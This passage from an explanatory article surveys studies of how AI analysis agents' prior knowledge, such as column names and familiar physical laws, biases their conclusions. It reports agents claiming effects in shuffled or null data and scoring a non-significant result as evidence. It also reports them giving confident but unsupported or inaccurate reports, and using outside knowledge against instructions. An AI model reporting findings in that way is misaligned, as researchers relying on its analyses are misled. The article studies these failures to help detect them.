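The agent answered yes to the school question, but its answers on the real data were too similar to its answers on the shuffled data. It didn't usually see an effect in the shuffled data, where its answers averaged 17. The overlap probably arose because its answers on the real data varied widely, with a standard deviation of 20, so some were as low as those on the shuffled data. This looks more like an unstable answer than an invented effect.

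For most datasets, five to ten runs were enough to give the same classification as the full set. The school question needed more than 50, and the mortgage question about 100.

The five changes had little effect on the average answers. In every dataset, the type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in scores, and most of the rest was variation between runs with the same change. In the instructor dataset, scores had a standard deviation of only 3.5, so no version's average can have been more than about two points from the average of the others. Scrambled names and stated beliefs therefore didn't produce that "yes" answer. The agent also wasn't repeating the published finding from memory regardless of the data, because its scores on shuffled data averaged 7.

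A stated belief mattered much more when Miao and colleagues made agents search through 100 statistical models, so this result may not hold for longer investigations.

The researchers then tested whether an agent could judge the stability of a conclusion without all these runs. Another GPT-5.2-Codex agent, which couldn't run anything, reviewed each analysis and its code and predicted how many of 100 slightly different repeats would give a higher score. On the real data, the rank correlation between its predictions and the share of other runs that did score higher was 0.34, where 1 would be a perfect ordering. On shuffled data it was 0.18. Most predictions were hedged, falling between 30 and 70. One analysis of shuffled data found that having children had no significant effect on affairs (p = 0.87), then treated this as evidence of an effect and scored the answer 80.

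The study used one main agent and mostly one kind of null data, and the agent may have seen the study's well-known datasets in training. The verdicts also depend on the comparison data. The football and mortgage questions no longer passed when the researchers replaced pure noise with data containing a weak real effect that explained 1% of the variation. The agent tended to say yes to the weak effect too.

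### When a name is evidence

Changing the column names would probably affect even an experienced data scientist, although the sanity-check paper says that its changes shouldn't. A person who knows that a column holds ages will check for impossible values and think about what else changes with age. They can't do either if the column is called "feature3", and if it is labelled "income", they may make the worse mistake of treating the ages as incomes.

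Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Variable names provide priors*, measured how much variable names help language models make predictions. They gave five models a few rows from each of 20 scientific datasets and asked them to predict the outcome for new rows. They scored the predictions with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average.

With five example rows, correct column names raised the median R² by 0.343 compared with no names. Names attached to the wrong columns raised it by only 0.046, and names from an unrelated field lowered it by 0.063. So most of the benefit depended on the names matching the values. With 100 examples, correct names added only 0.04, because the examples already contained most of the information the names could supply.

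The researchers also built a version of the two-pixel problem using the depth and width of a beam. Depth affects how far a beam bends much more than width does. In every example the models saw, the depth and width were equal, so the models couldn't tell from the examples which input mattered more. They then had to predict cases in which the two differed. Across 25 such tasks, the models based their predictions on the inputs' names, and swapping the names usually reversed the relation they predicted. With neutral names, they showed no preference.

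The names biased the predictions, but the models also responded to the data. The researchers replaced some of the examples with ones that contradicted the names, and scored the predictions from +1, for the relation the names implied, to −1, for the reverse. With no contradicting examples, models that saw the names scored 0.89. When all five examples contradicted the names, their score fell to −0.24, compared with −0.86 for models that did not see the names. In a larger test with 20 examples, the influence of the names fell towards zero as the number of contradicting examples grew. For four of the five models, the decline was close to what Bayes' rule predicts.

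One exception was a task about the strength of soil, where the models kept following the names even when all five examples contradicted them. This was reasonable if the five measurements were more likely to be wrong than to reveal a new law about soil.

The base model made a large difference too. On a scale from 0 (the names have no influence) to 1 (the examples have no influence), DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.04 and Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.81. When the examples couldn't settle the question, Gemini's typical error was 17% and DeepSeek's was 46%. Gemini's stronger prior helped there because the names pointed to the right answer, but it would also make Gemini slower to detect a real finding that contradicted that prior.

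These models made single predictions from short tables, which is simpler than running a whole analysis. *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data* (2026) reports a similar pattern when a model wrote code to learn from 250 rows. Hiding the names raised the average error over eight datasets by 1.1 percentage points, but lowered the error on two of them.

### Hiding the names of genes and companies

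A researcher may want an answer that doesn't use outside knowledge, even if that knowledge is sound. In *Epistemic Blinding*, Cuccarese (2026) gave Claude figures on 100 genes for each of four cancers and told it to rank the 20 best drug targets using only those figures. One version of each prompt had the real gene names, and the other replaced them with codes.

On average, 16% of Claude's top 20 genes changed when codes replaced the gene names. With names, Claude ranked KRAS first for colorectal cancer and cited existing drugs that act on it, though the data didn't mention any drugs. With codes, it ranked KRAS fifth. DPP8, a less famous gene, ranked third for a brain cancer with codes but ninth with names. In a similar test with about 500 large American companies, an average of seven of the 20 recommended shares (35%) changed.

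Claude's remark about KRAS shows that it used outside knowledge despite the instruction, but not that ranking KRAS first was wrong. Drugs that act on KRAS already exist, which is a good reason to consider it a drug target, and both versions recovered the same number of targets with approved drugs. Cuccarese claims only that comparing the coded rankings with the named ones shows how much the names contributed, not that the coded rankings are better.

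Even that measurement is uncertain for the cancers, because Cuccarese ran each version only once, so some of the 16% may be ordinary variation between runs. *Robustness is Important* (2025) found that reordering the variables or the examples could significantly change a language model's predictions, though the order contains no information about the subject. Repeating the same prompt and reordering the columns would show how much the answer varies when the information available to the model stays the same.

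Codes can also fail to hide the names they replace. A mutation rate of 42% in colorectal cancer, for example, is enough to identify KRAS. Some names also contain data. A chemical's formal name describes its structure, so replacing it with a code removes that information along with whatever the model associates with the name.

Outside knowledge is additional evidence only if it came from a source other than the data being analyzed. A gene may be well known partly because of earlier studies of the same mutation data. An agent that combined the gene's reputation with the data would then count the same observations twice.

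### Real laws and altered ones

When a researcher alters the laws of a simulated world, an agent's knowledge of the real world can mislead it, and the researcher knows the right answer. In *SCIGAME*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2026) built pairs of simulated experiments, one following a real law and the other an altered version of it. They used 20 well-known laws, such as those for pendulums and planetary orbits, and 24 relations from papers published between April and September 2026.

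An agent had to write a formula for the results, given either no data, four observations, or the chance to choose its own experiments. The table shows how often GPT-6 Astra's predictions for new inputs were all within tolerance. The figures in brackets show how often its formula was also exactly right.

| Laws | No data | Four observations | Own experiments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well known, real | 56.7% (36.7%) | 100% (66.7%) | 100% (63.3%) |
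| Well known, altered | 0% (0%) | 20.0% (0%) | 95.0% (1.7%) |
| From recent papers, real | 23.6% (0%) | 90.3% (20.8%) | 100% (19.4%) |
| From recent papers, altered | 0% (0%) | 41.7% (9.7%) | 98.6% (16.7%) |

In the condition without data, Astra could predict more than half of the well-known experiments from its expectations alone. Across the nine models tested, the share ranged from 20% to 60%, and none of them predicted any altered law. Anyone who saw only an agent's success with the real laws could easily conclude that its answers came from the data when the agent already had them.

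With four observations, Astra scored 100% on the well-known laws and 20% on the altered ones. Much of its success with the real laws therefore seems to have come from using knowledge to fill the gaps between observations, which was legitimate and worked because the laws were familiar. When Astra could choose its own experiments, it predicted 95% of the altered cases, so its expectations didn't stop it from learning from data.

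Astra almost never found the exact altered formula for a well-known law. Zhao and colleagues suggest that familiarity with a law may keep models from adopting an altered version, but the altered laws are also more complicated. For example, the changes to Coulomb's law of electric force include a new exponent, a further power of 1.2 and an interaction between the charges. The models had less chance to memorise relations from recent papers. For these, when Astra chose its own experiments, it found the exact formula about as often in the altered worlds as in the real ones. It often fitted polynomials, which can predict well without revealing the law.

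Another benchmark casts further doubt on whether familiarity is the main obstacle. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) first tested whether 14 models could write down 118 published formulas when given a list of the variables. They then altered each formula and let the models query a simulation of the result. For formulas that all the models could recall, they recovered the published part of the law 92% of the time, compared with 61% for formulas that none could recall. They recovered the complete altered law only 12% to 13% of the time, whether or not they could recall the original.

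SciGame's instructions also warned agents that its worlds might differ from familiar laws, a warning that an agent analysing ordinary data doesn't get. The simulations had no measurement noise, most of the tasks came from physics, and each condition had three repeats per task. A convincing explanation didn't reliably mean accurate predictions. On altered laws from recent papers, GPT-5.6 Terra's explanations scored 0.815 out of 1 when it chose its own experiments, but its formulas predicted the results within tolerance only 5.6% of the time. GPT-6 Astra graded the explanations, including its own.

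### Exploring without a question

*Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models without the warning or the question. The models explored simulated rooms with balls and boxes, where they could push things, throw them and build instruments. Their only instruction was "Explore freely and report what you learn." Fourteen rooms each had one altered law, such as heavier objects falling more slowly, and a fifteenth had ordinary physics.

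A result counted as a discovery only if it was correct, including the conditions under which the law applied, and the agent's own experiments supported it. GPT-6 Astra made discoveries in 7 of its 42 runs (16.7%). The other 11 models made none.

Claude Opus 5 also identified the altered law in 16.7% of its runs, but none of its reports had adequate evidence. Its correct answers were like the artery in the coarse scan, true but unsupported. The evidence supported 97.6% of Astra's reports, but most of them described only part of the law. In a room where red balls attracted one another, for example, Astra established the attraction but not how it changed with distance.

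Some agents did not follow up on the evidence. Gemini 3.7 Flash observed a red ball start moving again after a pause but continued its planned tests, while Astra stopped to investigate and found the law. Gemini used an average of only 11 of its 100 turns, so it may have treated the job as finished rather than explained the motion away.

Yang and colleagues then told Astra that the laws might be altered and gave it a clue for each room. Its discovery rate rose to 28.6%. They added the warning and the clues together, so the study can't show how much the warning alone helped. Raising the turn limit to 500 didn't help, because Astra still stopped after about 40.

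The ordinary room served as a null-data test. The AI judge rejected 13 of the 36 reports on it (36.1%) for claiming altered laws or giving unsupported explanations. DeepSeek-Flash, for instance, concluded that a decorative tile had low friction after comparing pushes on a ball that was already moving. An agent can evidently miss a strange law in one room and invent one in another, so telling agents to expect surprises could increase both correct and false reports of strange laws.

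The low discovery rate is weak evidence that agents stick to familiar physics. The standard for a discovery was demanding, a single AI model judged the reports, and Yang and colleagues don't report how well people would do in the same rooms.

### Separating knowledge from bias

If an agent's answer changes when a researcher hides the column names, the names may have biased the original answer, or the agent may have lost information it needed. Comparing the two answers can't distinguish these cases, but it becomes informative if the researcher also varies the amount of evidence.

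Imagine an agent that studies whether a new lubricant cools a bearing. From the column name, it expects a fall of 2 °C, give or take 1 °C. Each measurement has a standard deviation of 4 °C, and the measurements average a rise of 1 °C. With codes in place of names, assume that the agent has no expectation and reports the average. By the rule that weights each source by one over its variance, the agent with names should give these answers:

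| Measurements | Weight of the expectation | Estimate with names | Estimate with codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | −1.4 °C | +1.0 °C |
| 16 | 0.50 | −0.5 °C | +1.0 °C |
| 144 | 0.10 | +0.7 °C | +1.0 °C |

With four measurements, the two versions disagree about whether the lubricant heats or cools the bearing, though neither has made a mistake. With 144 measurements, they should nearly agree. If the agent with names still reports a fall of 1.4 °C, its expectation has 80% of the weight instead of the 10% it should have under Bayes' rule, so the prior is distorting the result.

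To run this test on an AI assistant, a researcher can take datasets of increasing size, plant an effect in each that contradicts the usual expectation, and give the assistant one version with names and another with codes. Each version needs several runs so that random variation isn't mistaken for an effect of the names. The researcher doesn't need access to the model's internal prior, but does have to say how strong a reasonable expectation would be, and experts may disagree about that.

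An answer that stays the same after every change of name and prompt can still be biased. The agent may have recognised the dataset from its values, or it may make the same modelling choice every time, as all 150 of Gao and Xiao's agents did when they fitted straight-line trends. Reversing the effect in the data can expose the first problem and some cases of the second. If the agent still reports the original direction, the data didn't determine its answer. If the agent reports the new direction but consistently gets the size wrong, the researcher would need to plant an effect of known size to detect the error.

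More data of the same kind won't help when the question lies in the null space. If every beam's depth equals its width, even a million beams can't separate the effects of the two, so the choice between them still depends on the variable names. An assistant could reasonably give the usual engineering answer, provided it reports that the answer came from engineering knowledge and not from the beam data. Testing that answer would require measuring a beam whose depth and width differ.
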